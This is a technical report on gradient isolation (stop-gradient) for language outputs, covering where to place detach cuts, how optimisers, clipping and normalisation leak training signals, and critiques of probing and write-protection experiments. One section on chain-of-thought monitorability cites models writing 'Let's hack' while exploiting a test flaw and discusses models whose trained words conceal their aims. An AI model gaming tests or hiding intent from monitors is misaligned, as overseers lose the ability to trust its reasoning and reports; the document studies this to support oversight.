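# Gradient isolation of language outputs: how detaching a model's words from a training objective works, and what it guarantees

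## What detaching does, and what people want from it

Gradient isolation lets one part of a neural network learn from a given objective while another part does not. Programmers do this with an operation called *detach* or *stop-gradient*, which treats a number inside the computation as a constant, so that training makes no adjustment through that number to whatever produced it. This report covers the operation's use on language outputs, or text for short, which are the words a model emits as answers, reports about itself or written reasoning. For example, a robot may have a module that describes what its sensors detect, and a game-playing program may explain its moves. The builder of such a system may want to promise that training it to produce text won't change the rest of the system, or that training the rest of the system won't affect the text. Detaching supports one of these promises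 better than the other.

### Loss, gradient and the computation graph

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a second formula, the loss, measures how wrong the network's output is as a single number. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next examples.

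A network with two weights and an input *x* = 2 is enough to show how a computer finds the gradient. The first part of the network multiplies *x* by a weight *a* = 3 to get *h* = 6. The second part multiplies *h* by a weight *b* = 0.5 to get the output *y* = 3. If the target is 1 and the loss is *L* = (*y* − 1)², then *L* = 4. The computation graph shows each quantity as a point, with an arrow to every quantity computed directly from it. The forward pass follows the arrows from input to loss.

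The backward pass starts at the loss and follows the arrows in reverse, multiplying derivatives using the chain rule of calculus. The derivative of *L* with respect to *y* is 2(*y* − 1) = 4. Since *y* = *b* × *h*, the entry for *b* is 4 × 6 = 24, and the derivative with respect to *h* is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The training signal reaches *a* through *h*, so the entry for *a* is the derivative with respect to *h* times the derivative of *h* = *a* × *x* with respect to *a*, which is 2 × 2 = 4.

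This is backpropagation, which became popular mainly through work that David Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) that independent researchers reinvented it at various times. They describe it as a special case of automatic differentiation, in which a library breaks a program into elementary operations and combines their known derivatives. Automatic differentiation handles loops and branches because it needs only the operations that ran. The programmer writes the forward pass, and the library works out the backward pass along every path that the designer hasn't explicitly closed.

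### The same value forward, zero backward

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as SG{*f*} = *f*, with the gradient of SG{*f*} equal to 0. The forward pass uses the value unchanged, and the backward pass stops there because the gradient is zero. If the second part in the example above reads SG{*h*} instead of *h*, the output is still 3 and the loss is still 4. The entry for *b* is still 24, so the second part keeps learning, but the entry for *a* drops from 4 to 0, so the first part doesn't change.

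The operation is called `torch.Tensor.detach` in PyTorch, `tf.stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and `jax.lax.stop_gradient` in JAX. JAX's documentation illustrates it with x² at x = 3. The result is 9 either way, but stopping the gradient changes it from 6 to 0.

Detaching returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of 0, and no ordinary function does both. A function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1 everywhere, and a function of a real number whose derivative is 0 everywhere returns the same value for all inputs. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) therefore treats detaching as a marker that the rules of differentiation must handle separately, since it corresponds to no "formal mathematical function".

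Shen and colleagues make the idea precise by treating the weights as if they were two copies, one used outside a stop-gradient and one used inside it. The library differentiates with respect to the outside copy only, then sets the two copies equal. They call the result a semi-gradient, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning (training by reward). It need not be the gradient of the loss as written, and it may not be the gradient of any loss.

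*Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-weight example in which detaching a value produces updates that are not the gradient of any smooth function. The expression is *w*₁ × SG{*w*₂} − (ε/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), where SG detaches *w*₂ and ε is a small positive number. Automatic differentiation returns the pair (*w*₂ − ε*w*₁, −ε*w*₂). In the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which the first entry changes with *w*₂ must equal the rate at which the second changes with *w*₁, but here the rates are 1 and 0. In the paper's simulations, this system settled down when both weights learned at the same speed and became unstable when the second learned eight times more slowly.

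Detaching a target can reverse the direction of a weight's update. JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* gives an example from temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate of how good a situation is against a target built partly from the model's own next estimate. The update to the three weights is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with the target detached and (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without detaching, so the first weight moves in the opposite direction even though the loss is the same. A logged loss curve therefore doesn't show which parts of a system the loss trained.

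None of this makes detaching suspect in itself. Shen and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of losses, training with the stop-gradient is stationary exactly where the model agrees with its own target. Their worry also concerns models that appear on both sides of the stop-gradient. If a language part has its own weights and takes a detached *h* as input, its update is the ordinary gradient of its own loss, computed on inputs that shift as the first part learns.

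Most everyday uses of detaching are more modest. One is in computing the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With scores of 1000 and 1001, the exponentials overflow the computer's number format. The remedy in TensorFlow's documentation is to subtract the largest score first. That leaves −1 and 0, which give the correct probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73, because subtracting the same number from every score never changes a softmax. The documented code also stops the gradient through the maximum, since with tied scores the gradient could flow to the wrong input. JAX stops it too, for efficiency.

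Detaching the subtracted number leaves the gradient unchanged, because the output does not depend on that number. Detaching a model's words or its internal state does change the gradient, since these influence the loss.

### Three promises

The first part of the example now represents a system's core, which perceives, predicts or acts, and the second represents the part that produces words. The task loss measures how badly the core does its job, and the language loss measures how far the words are from some target text.

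*Core protection* is the claim that the language loss does not change the core's weights. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020), an agent explores an environment while a separate decoder uses the agent's internal state to answer questions about the colours, shapes and positions of objects. No gradient from the decoder flows back into the agent. If it did, training on the questions would teach the agent what the questions are meant to measure. The arrow from *h* to *y* therefore carries values forward but no gradient backward. JAX's tutorial lists this as one use of the operation, for cases where a loss should affect only some of the weights.

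*Text protection* is the claim that the task loss, or a reward, does not change what the model says. A chess program has it if winning and losing do not change its commentary on any given position. Strict text protection requires that the task loss have no backward route to any weight that helps produce the text. The cut at *h* leaves such a route open. If the task loss moves *a* from 3 to 2, *h* falls from 6 to 4 and the output *y* falls from 3 to 2, even though *b* has not changed. A designer who cannot close every such route can make only the weaker claim that the task loss does not train the language part's own weights.

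*Objective independence* is the claim that the task loss or reward has the same value regardless of the text. A delivery robot's reward has this property if the robot gets the same score for the same route whether its log contains "all well" or "lost". Detaching the text does not change its forward effect on the task loss, because a detached value is still in the loss. For example, the loss (SG{*y*} − 1)² equals 4 when *y* is 3 and 1 when *y* is 2, but its gradient is zero in both cases. Gradient descent through this graph cannot exploit the difference, but an engineer can by keeping the better-scoring of two trained versions. A policy gradient, which makes sampled words more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, can also exploit it.

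Objective independence requires that the loss not depend on the text, even indirectly through an action the model chooses after reading its own words. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, does not meet this requirement because it is meant to change the answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose something close to objective independence for an entire system. Their predictor would learn only from a fixed dataset and a fixed prior (its starting assumptions). Its deployed answers would generate no training signal, and the consequences of those answers would play no part in choosing later versions. A computation graph cannot show whether this last condition holds, because the choice between versions happens outside the graph. The proposal is a design with a conditional safety argument, and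 it gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that prepares the training text.

### What "architectural guarantee" means

Advocates of isolation often call it an architectural guarantee, meaning a property that follows from the wiring of the system and holds for every input at every training step. Core protection can be guaranteed in this way. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the routes from the loss back to that weight, and each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it. If every route crosses a detach, every product contains a zero, so the sum is always zero. Anyone with the complete graph can check this without running tests, but the check has to cover every route, because one overlooked route can make the sum nonzero.

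The alternative is to measure the model's tendencies after training. A team might try ten thousand prompts and find no sign that the language loss altered the core's behaviour. That result would be useful, but it would apply only to those prompts and that version of the model.

Engineers who need a network's outputs to stay within fixed limits make the same distinction. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build certain limits into a layer of the network so that they hold for all inputs, and contrast this with penalties for violations, which offer no guarantee. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) also note that penalties during training do not ensure compliance once the network is in use. Their own method comes with regularity conditions, as guarantees of this kind usually do. Both methods constrain a network's outputs, whereas a detach constrains only how a loss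 can change weights, so its guarantee does not cover whether the words are true.

Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, applies the distinction to language by requiring that the gradient of any language-derived loss with respect to the protected weights be exactly zero. The experiments used a layer that sorts what an agent perceives into 64 symbols. When gradients from object labels trained that layer, it collapsed to about two symbols in four of five runs. Five modified versions kept more symbols in use but named at most 9.4% of objects correctly, against 2.8% by chance. Fang argues that several of these modifications only made the gradient too weak to matter, and that the remedy is to cut the gradient and supply the labels through another channel. The protected version kept all 64 symbols and named roughly 50% of objects correctly.

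The experiment does not separate the effect of cutting the language gradient from the effect of freezing the layer. The protected layer was a fixed random projection that no loss could train, so it could not have collapsed. The definition of core protection is still sound, but the broader claim that language gradients can never safely enter such a layer needs more evidence than six variants in one small setting.

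### Why anyone wants untrained words

Isolation appeals to people who want to use a model's words as evidence about the model. If training rewards a model for saying that it has no hidden aims, it will tend to say so whether or not it has any, so the statement is evidence of how the model was trained, not of what its aims are. Words that training never shaped to please people look like better evidence about the system that produced them.

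Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that developers select for certain statements about consciousness, and other people later cite those statements as if they were independent of the selection. She calls this "evidential laundering". She traced such statements through two families of openly published models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text the models first learned from, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues that came afterwards. She concludes that trained denials are no more admissible as evidence than trained affirmations. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and she does not claim that her data settle the question for much larger commercial systems.

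Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* about models trained to think in writing before they answer. If training scores only the final answer, the written reasoning may contain things the answer is rewarded for not showing, such as an intent to misbehave. They point to models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning while exploiting a flaw in a test. When a user prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as its other outputs. Even when training scores only the answer, Korbak and colleagues doubt that the reasoning is fully separate from it, because the same weights usually produce both. They also concede that some direct training of the reasoning might make models safer, and that a rule against it would give up that benefit.

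Freedom from pressure is not enough either to make a machine's statement evidence of its inner state. Šekrst requires that the statement be about the machine that produces it and that it be causally connected to the state it reports. A model that has completed only its first phase of training, and has not yet been rewarded for pleasing users, fails the first condition because its "I" does not refer to the machine. Isolation is relevant to the second condition because it keeps one rival cause of the words out of training. In the two-weight example, the forward arrow from *h* to *y* stays open, so the output is causally connected to the core's state. But how the language part turns that state into words still depends on the target texts in its own loss, which people choose.

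## Placing the cut and checking it in the code

A detach protects particular weights from a particular loss, so "we detached the language part" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. Building core protection takes five steps:

1. Name the loss that must have no influence.
2. Name every weight it must not change, including small ones such as the scale and shift inside a normalisation layer.
3. List every path from the loss back to those weights.
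4. Detach a value on each path.
5. Test the gradients, then test the weights after an update.

### One core with two heads

A core with a single weight is enough to try this out. The core multiplies an input *x* = 1 by a weight *a* = 2 to get its state, *h* = 2. The network also has two heads, each of which turns the core's state into one kind of output. The language head computes *r* = *b* × *h* with *b* = 3, which gives *r* = 6, a number standing in for text. Its target is 4. The action head computes *p* = *c* × *h* with *c* = 1, which gives *p* = 2. Its target is 5.

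Each loss is half the squared error, so the language loss is ½(6 − 4)² = 2 and the action loss is ½(2 − 5)² = 4.5. The half cancels the 2 that differentiation produces, so the derivative of each loss with respect to its head's output is the error, which is 2 for the language head and −3 for the action head.

Without a cut, the language loss sends a gradient of 2 × 3 = 6 back to *h* and on to *a*. The action loss sends −3 × 1 = −3. Training on the sum of the two losses gives *a* a gradient of 3, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes *a* from 2 to 1.7. The action loss alone would have taken it to 2.3, so the language loss here reverses the direction in which the core learns.

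The cut belongs on the branch from *h* into the language head, so that the head computes *b* × SG{*h*}. The language loss then gives *a* no gradient, while *b* still gets its gradient of 2 × 2 = 4. Two other positions look similar in code but have quite different effects.

| Position of the detach | Language loss to *a* | Language loss to *b* | Action loss to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detach | 6 | 4 | −3 |
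| On *h*, entering the language head only | none | 4 | −3 |
| On *h*, before both heads | none | 4 | none |
| On *r*, after the language head | none | none | −3 |

Detaching *h* before both heads protects the core from the language loss but also stops the core from learning anything. Detaching *r* protects the core but leaves the language head untrained. If a test checks only that the language loss doesn't reach *a*, it passes in both cases. The test also needs to assert that *b* receives a gradient from the language loss and that *a* receives one from the action loss.

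A call to `detach` can also fail to cut the gradient. In PyTorch, `detach` returns a new tensor (an array of numbers) and leaves the original connected, so a line that only calls `h.detach()` without storing the result has no effect on training.

The opposite mistake is cutting the gradient unintentionally. TensorFlow's guide to automatic differentiation lists several ways this can happen. The gradient is lost if the program does one step of the calculation in NumPy, a separate numerical library, or if the path passes through integers or strings. It is also lost if the program stores a value in a variable and reads it back later, because the library has access to the stored value but not to the calculation that produced it.

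Programs represent a model's words as integer token IDs, which don't carry gradients, so a gradient test across sampled words will find no path whether or not the code detaches them. The result also doesn't rule out a reward that trains the words by another method.

### What a correct cut leaves open

With the cut in the right place, one training step on the action loss raises *a* from 2 to 2.3. The core's state *h* also rises to 2.3, so the language head's output goes from 6 to 6.9 even though *b* has not changed. The language loss rises from 2 to about 4.2. Core protection still holds after this step, but text protection does not.

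The change may not show in the text. If the language head trains in the same step, *b* falls from 3 to 2.6 and the output becomes 2.6 × 2.3 = 5.98, almost the same as before. This is because the change in the core's state and the change in how the head translates it nearly cancel.

A detached value can also influence the core if it multiplies a loss. Suppose a designer wants examples that the model describes as important to count for more, and multiplies the action loss by the language head's output, *r*. With *r* = 6 and an action loss of 4.5, the weighted loss is 6 × 4.5 = 27. If *r* stays connected, the model can lower this loss without improving its actions, because *b* receives a gradient of 4.5 × 2 = 9, which pushes *r* down so that errors count for less. Detaching *r* inside the product is sensible because it removes this gradient.

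With *r* connected, the product rule gives the gradient for *a* two terms. The action loss's gradient times the output is −3 × 6 = −18, and the action loss times the output's derivative is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, for a total of −4.5. The detach removes the 13.5 and leaves −18, six times the unweighted gradient of −3. The words therefore still control how much the core learns, even though no gradient flows back through them. An output of 12 would make the gradient −36, an output of 0 would stop the core from learning from that example, and a negative output would train the core to do worse.

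The design satisfies core protection for any single gradient, since the language loss has no backward route to *a*. Comparing the core after one step with and without the language loss also shows no difference, because both versions start with *b* = 3, multiply by 6, and take *a* to 3.8. But *b* is then 2.6 in the version that trained on language and 3 in the other, so the multipliers at the next step are 9.88 and 11.4, and the two cores diverge from there.

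A more direct test is to hold every weight fixed, change the value of the text, and recompute the gradient of the task loss on the core. In the original design the gradient stays at −3 whatever the text, while in the weighted design it doubles when the text changes from 6 to 12. This test also detects text that influences training through an `if` statement, such as code that skips a training example when *r* is above 5. Control statements are not differentiable, according to TensorFlow's guide, so checking for a gradient through the text would miss this influence.

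In PyTorch, the language head can even alter the core's state directly, because the detached tensor shares its storage with the original and overwriting one overwrites the other. If the language head halves its input in place before the action head runs, *h* drops from 2 to 1, the action error becomes −4 instead of −3, and *a* moves to 2.4 instead of 2.3. PyTorch's correctness checks catch some of these edits, but not reliably. Recording *h* before and after the language head runs shows whether it has changed, and copying the detached tensor before modifying it prevents the problem.

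### Absent is better evidence than zero

Core protection fails most simply when the designer forgets a second path. Suppose the language head also reads an undetached confidence signal, *k* = 0.5 × *h*, and adds it to its output. The output is now 7, the error is 3, and *a* receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. That is a seventh of the 10.5 it would receive if neither path were cut, so the core drifts slowly during training on language, and an engineer could easily mistake the drift for noise.

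Extra paths of this kind come from ordinary design choices. A head may take input from an earlier layer as well as the last one, or share a table of word representations with the core. The core may also compute the target of the language loss. Each of these paths needs its own cut or separate weights.

A test can find such a path by differentiating the language loss alone with respect to every core weight and requiring each gradient to be absent, not merely zero. A gradient is absent when the library finds no path from the loss to the weight, but it can be zero even when a path exists. If the target in the example were 6 instead of 4, the error would be 0, and the uncut path would send a gradient of exactly 0 to *a* on that example and a different value on the next. Multiplying the language loss by a coefficient of 0 also produces zero gradients without removing the path.

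PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad` can make the distinction, but its settings matter. With `allow_unused=False`, the function raises an error if the calculation left out any of the supplied weights. This error does not prove isolation, because one disconnected weight in a list of a hundred core weights triggers it even if the other ninety-nine are still connected. The stricter test is to set `allow_unused=True` and check that every entry in the result is `None`, PyTorch's value for an absent gradient. The option `materialize_grads` has to stay off, because it replaces each `None` with zeros.

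An equivalent test works for code that uses the usual backward pass. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, clearing old gradients with `set_to_none=True` and then running a backward pass guarantees that `.grad` is `None` for every weight that received no gradient. The backward pass must start from the language loss alone, because the action loss is supposed to produce gradients in the core.

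TensorFlow also returns `None` for an unconnected weight unless the programmer asks for zeros, but JAX's own example of a stopped gradient returns 0.0. A connected weight can also have a zero gradient by accident, so a JAX test has to make this unlikely by repeating the check with random weights, inputs and targets. Any nonzero result proves that a path exists, but repeated zeros are weaker evidence of a cut than `None`. A cleaner approach in JAX is to differentiate the language loss with respect to the language head's weights only, so that the program never computes a language gradient for the core.

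Even an absent gradient rules out a path only through the operations that ran. In an example from TensorFlow's guide, an `if` statement chooses between two variables. The variable on the branch taken gets a gradient of 1, and the other gets `None`. Similarly, if a language head reads from an extra core layer only for long inputs, tests on short inputs won't detect a gradient path through that layer. The gradient test has to run once for each mode of the code, or the designer has to read the code and show that no branch adds a path.

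### Clipping: one limit for all the gradients

After the backward pass, an optimiser turns the gradients into weight changes. Some operations at this stage treat all the weights together, so the language loss can affect the core even though it contributed nothing to the core's gradient.

Gradient clipping, which prevents one unusual batch (the group of examples used in a step) from causing an enormous update, is the clearest case. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes a single norm, or overall length, as if all the gradients supplied formed one long vector. If the norm exceeds a limit, the function shrinks all of them. The code in Flax's *Upgrading my codebase to Optax*, a guide for JAX users, shows the rule by multiplying every gradient by the same number, the smaller of 1 and the limit divided by the norm.

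In the example, with *c* frozen for simplicity, the core's gradient has norm 3 and the language head's has norm 4, so their combined norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a clipping limit of 1, both gradients are multiplied by 1/5, which reduces the core's norm to 0.6. Without the language head's gradient, clipping would reduce the core's norm only to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, *a* ends at 2.06 with the language loss and 2.1 without it.

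Clipping doesn't change the direction of the core's step, so the language loss acts on the core like a change in its learning rate. The core learns slowly whenever the language loss is high. If the head's gradient jumps to 40, the core's share falls to about 0.07. Faulty values are worse, and by default PyTorch's clipping function doesn't raise an error when the norm is infinite or undefined. An infinite gradient in the language head reduces the core's finite gradients to zero for that step, and an undefined one makes them undefined too.

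Clipping the core and the language head separately fixes this. In PyTorch, this means calling the clipping function once for each group of weights. In Optax, the standard optimiser library for JAX, the `partition` function gives each group its own optimiser, which can include the clipping. A test for this leak needs a batch with a large language gradient, because clipping has no effect below the limit. Multiplying the language loss by 1,000 is a crude but reliable way to get one.

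### Normalisation: statistics that need no gradient

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the mean and spread of the current batch. If the core contains such a layer and one batch mixes examples for the two heads, the language examples change how the core processes the action examples. For example, if two action examples enter the layer with values of 1 and 3, their mean is 2, so the layer shifts the 3 to +1. Adding two language examples with values of 5 and 7 raises the mean to 4, so the same 3 shifts to −1. The action loss then trains the core on different numbers. Detaching doesn't prevent this, because the change happens in the forward pass.

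Separate batches solve only part of this problem. During training, PyTorch's batch normalisation also keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, which it uses in evaluation. By default, each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated estimate. If the running mean is 2 and a batch of language examples with a mean of 7 passes through the core, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5. Ten such batches would bring it to about 5.3. The core then behaves differently in evaluation, even though no weight has changed.

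Putting the core in evaluation mode while it processes language examples keeps them from updating these normalisation estimates. Disabling gradients does not have this effect. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the two settings are independent, so a core wrapped in a no-gradient block but left in training mode still updates its estimates from the language batch. Another solution is to use a type of normalisation that treats each example separately, such as layer normalisation.

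The symptom is that the core's trainable weights match those of a model that never saw the language data, but its test results differ. PyTorch stores the running estimates separately from the trainable weights, so a comparison of the weights alone will miss them. The comparison has to cover the core's complete saved state.

### Momentum and weight decay

Many training programs alternate between a step on the action loss and a step on the language loss. The core's weights should not change during a language step. Whether they do depends on whether the optimiser receives a gradient of zero or no gradient at all.

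In gradient descent, weight decay and momentum can each move a weight whose gradient is zero. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and momentum carries part of each earlier step into the next. In the update rule in PyTorch's *SGD*, the optimiser first adds a multiple of the weight to its gradient. It then adds a fraction of the previous total and moves the weight by that sum times the learning rate.

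With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks *a* from 2 to 1.998 even when its gradient is zero, and this small shrinkage recurs at every language step. Momentum can move *a* much further. Suppose an action step with a gradient of −3 has just moved *a* from 2 to 2.3, and momentum keeps 0.9 of the previous total. A language step with a zero gradient on *a* then moves it to 2.57, the next moves it to about 2.81, and a long run of language steps would bring it close to 5.

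All of that push is left over from the action loss. But the number of language steps determines how much of it takes effect before the next action step, so the core's final weights depend on the language schedule. Training on both losses at every step removes this dependence, because decay and momentum then act on the core just as they would without the language loss.

PyTorch's optimisers skip any weight whose gradient is `None`, but they may still update one whose gradient is zero. A code example in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* shows this with the Adam optimiser, which keeps running statistics for each weight. Adam uses those statistics to update a weight even when its gradient is zero, but leaves the weight unchanged once the gradient is `None`. PyTorch now clears gradients to `None` by default. In code that still clears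 them to zero, the core's weights can change during steps that train only the language head.

JAX programs can't rely on skipping, since a stopped gradient there is a zero, and Optax's `add_decayed_weights` adds decay to every weight that its mask doesn't exclude. The programmer must therefore freeze the core explicitly. Optax's `masked` doesn't do this, because it applies an optimiser to the selected weights and passes the updates for the rest through unchanged, so their raw gradients become their updates. If a programmer uses `masked` in place of a detach, the language gradient of 6 becomes the update to *a*. Optax adds updates to the weights, so *a* jumps from 2 to 8, in the direction that increases the loss.

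`set_to_zero` does freeze weights, by replacing their updates with zeros. It has to come after weight decay and momentum, or they will make the updates nonzero again. Optax also offers `selective_transform`, which combines the steps, but `True` in its mask freezes a weight, whereas `True` in the mask for `masked` selects a weight for the optimiser. A mask copied from one to the other would train the core and freeze the language head.

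### Comparing two training runs

The gradient test doesn't detect the effects of clipping, normalisation or momentum, so a designer also needs to test the finished update. To do this, the designer saves the model, the optimiser's internal state and the state of the random number generator, then trains two copies from that saved point, one with the language loss and one without it. The two cores should be identical to the last digit. Even a small tolerance can hide the changes this test is meant to catch, since weight decay moved *a* by only 0.002 in the example above.

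How the programmer removes the language loss determines which leaks the comparison can detect. Setting its coefficient to zero still sends the language examples through the core, so both copies accumulate the same distorted normalisation statistics and the test passes despite the leak. Leaving out the language examples exposes it. The comparison can detect a leak through momentum only if the control copy skips the language steps, because if it took them with zero gradient, momentum would move both cores by the same amount.

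The comparison can also raise false alarms. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and leaving out the language head may change which random numbers the core receives. The cores can then differ even if the isolation works. Giving the core its own random number generator or turning dropout off for the test prevents this. Some calculations on graphics processors also vary slightly from run to run, so it's worth training the control copy twice first. If those two runs don't match, a mismatch with the other copy isn't evidence that the isolation failed.

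One step is too few because the weighted loss showed no difference until the second step, and momentum carries nothing over until there has been an earlier action step. A few dozen steps on a small version of the model, including some with an inflated language loss, take little enough compute to repeat after every change to the code. Repeating them matters because a later edit can open a path that did not exist when the designer made the original list.

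If the cores differ, switching off one mechanism at a time will usually locate the cause. If the difference disappears when clipping is off, the shared norm is the likely cause, and if only the running estimates differ, the likely cause is normalisation. If the cores still differ with clipping, decay and momentum all off and the normalisation layers in evaluation mode, the most likely explanation is a missed gradient path, and the gradient test will show which weights it reaches. The comparison works just as well on systems whose heads are large language models, but if a separate program computes the reward, a further test must check what that program reads.

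## Giving the language part its own weights

Core protection is exact when the language part is a separate network with its own weights and its only input from the core is a detached copy of the core's state. Within a training step, this holds as long as the optimiser and the normalisation layers don't link the two networks. Researchers have used this design to question an exploring agent without teaching it the answers, and to keep object labels from disturbing what a simulated agent perceives. Robot builders have reversed the design to protect a language model from the loss that trains a robot's movements.

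### Questions the agent never learned from

To find out what a network's internal state contains, researchers often train a small second network, called a probe, to extract one property from that state, such as an agent's position. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues instead used a single decoder that takes questions in English and can extract many properties.

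The agent moves around an L-shaped virtual room that holds up to 20 objects, in 50 possible shapes and 10 colours. It receives only a small first-person image and earns a point each time it reaches an object it hasn't yet visited. Its memory is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The decoder is another recurrent network that starts from a detached copy of that state, processes the question for 12 steps and picks a one-word answer. The simulator supplies the correct answers used to train the decoder. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object asked about could be out of view, so the answer had to come from memory.

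They compared three isolated agents. One learned only from the exploration reward. Another also learned contrastively, by telling the true future view apart from views from other episodes. The third, SimCore, learned to generate images of what it would see next. As a control, they attached a decoder to an agent that received blank images, to measure how often guessing succeeds. They also trained an agent with no stop-gradient, so the question loss also shaped its perception and memory.

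The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine question types, and for all nine together.

| Agent | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Is there an object of this shape? | Number of objects of a colour | Colour of an object near another | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 4 | 10 | 63 | 24 | 9 | 29 |
| Reward only | 4 | 10 | 54 | 38 | 9 | 31 |
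| Contrastive prediction | 6 | 8 | 64 | 39 | 10 | 32 |
| SimCore | 72 | 81 | 72 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Trained on the questions | 96 | 81 | 60 | 57 | 72 | 63 |

Every agent that could see passed each object more than once in an episode, so it had received enough information to answer. SimCore's 72% on shapes, against 4% for guessing, shows that its final state still contained the shapes in a form the decoder could use. Because of the detach, training on the questions can't have put that information there. The agent trained on the questions scored 96%, but its training taught it to store shapes, so its score shows only that an agent of this kind can learn to answer the question from what it sees.

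A right answer doesn't show that the agent used the information when deciding where to go. The decoder learned from the simulator's answers how to turn states into words, and the agent would have acted the same way without the decoder. Some right answers are also guesses. On one type of question that compares two counts, SimCore scored 73%, but accuracy with blank images was 70%. The decoder may also compute part of the answer itself, since SimCore's accuracy rose as decoding steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell with more steps.

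To check whether the decoder had merely memorised pairs of colours and shapes, Das and colleagues also left certain pairs out of its training. For example, it might learn about blue cars and green tables but never blue tables. SimCore's accuracy on the missing pairs was lower than on the familiar ones but still well above chance. The agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment, with the same training settings.

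A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the information is missing. The contrastive agent scored no better than chance on shape questions, but a different probe reconstructed a map of the room more accurately from its state than from the reward-only agent's. Its state therefore contained layout information that the question decoder didn't turn into answers. For the reward-only agent, the decoder failed on shape questions at every depth Das and colleagues tried. This makes it more likely that the shape information was missing, though a different kind of decoder might still have found it.

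An agent trained on the questions doesn't always give an upper limit either. It scored 60% on whether an object was present, below SimCore's 72% and the 63% for blank images. Das and colleagues suggest that learning to explore and to answer many types of question at once involves trade-offs.

This system also has objective independence, because the answers affect neither the exploration reward nor what the agent does next. It doesn't have text protection, since further training on exploration can change the answers. This is an advantage for a probe, because answers that stayed the same while the state changed would be useless for studying the agent.

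### Naming symbols without a gradient

Fang applied the same separation to a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will perceive after each action. Language gradients had made the model's symbol layer collapse. Fang's rule, called write protection, blocks these gradients from that layer and everything before it.

In the protected system, the model compresses each view into 32 numbers, *z*. A fixed random matrix turns these into 64 scores, and the position of the highest score is the view's symbol. A small classifier learns to name objects from *z*, and a single detach on its input keeps its gradients out of the rest of the model.

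The detach leaves the symbols without names, so Fang names them by counting. Each time the agent sees an object and a scripted teacher labels it, the program adds one to the table entry for the object's symbol and label. If symbol 17 has occurred ten times with "red cube" and twice with "blue ball", the table returns "red cube". The table has no weights and receives no gradient.

Counting fails when several objects produce the same symbol, because the table returns only the most common label. Fang adds a clustering step that detects conflicting labels on a symbol and splits it into sub-symbols. Of 36 objects, the table named 35 correctly (97.2%) with splitting and 8 (22.2%) without. Fang ran this three times with identical results, but the clustering has no randomness once the encoder (the network that processes the images) is fixed, so the repeats add no independent evidence.

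Fang reports eight collisions among the 36 objects. If this means that all the objects shared eight symbols, the table without splitting could name only one object per symbol, which gives exactly 8 out of 36. In that case the random layer hardly distinguishes the objects, and most of the distinctions come from the clustering, which uses the encoder's much richer features.

Splitting also lets labels influence the symbols, because conflicting labels determine which symbols divide. This breaks no rule about gradients, and it doesn't affect Fang's world model, which makes its predictions from *z* and not from the symbols. If a system's core did use the symbols, however, labels could change the core's behaviour in a way that no gradient test would detect.

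### What Fang's experiments tested

Fang reports no collapse in 32 runs of the protected system, across three encoders and two simulated environments. This is weak evidence that detaching prevents collapse, because the protected layer was frozen and could not have collapsed anyway. Even if the layer had not been frozen, no gradient could have reached it through its output, which is an integer.

The test for collapse was also lenient, because a run counted as collapsed only if it used two or fewer symbols. The 32 protected runs used between 13 and 28 of the 64 symbols. Four of the unprotected variants used between 4 and 17, so they would have passed too, although they failed to learn the labels.

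The detach did protect the trainable network that produces *z*, but Fang didn't compare versions with and without it for that network. A direct test would use a symbol layer that keeps learning from the world model's own predictions. The label gradients would reach it in one group of runs and be detached in the other. If the layer collapsed only in the first group, the label gradients would be the cause.

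One of Fang's figures, 7.9 ± 6.2 percentage points, appears with two meanings. In one passage it is the gain in naming accuracy when a language signal enters the model's continuous features before a protected symbol layer. In another it is the loss of symbol diversity when language gradients reach that layer. The first passage gives a range of 1.0 to 12.9 points across runs. For three runs with that average and spread, the 95% confidence interval is about −7.5 to 23 points, so the figure doesn't establish a gain. The collapse to about two symbols is better evidence of the harm that language gradients do.

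### Language that arrives before the cut

A detach has no effect on earlier training. In three of Fang's protected runs, the frozen encoder was CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. No language loss changed CLIP's weights during the experiment, so those runs satisfied the write-protection rule, but their symbols still depended on distinctions that CLIP had learned from captions.

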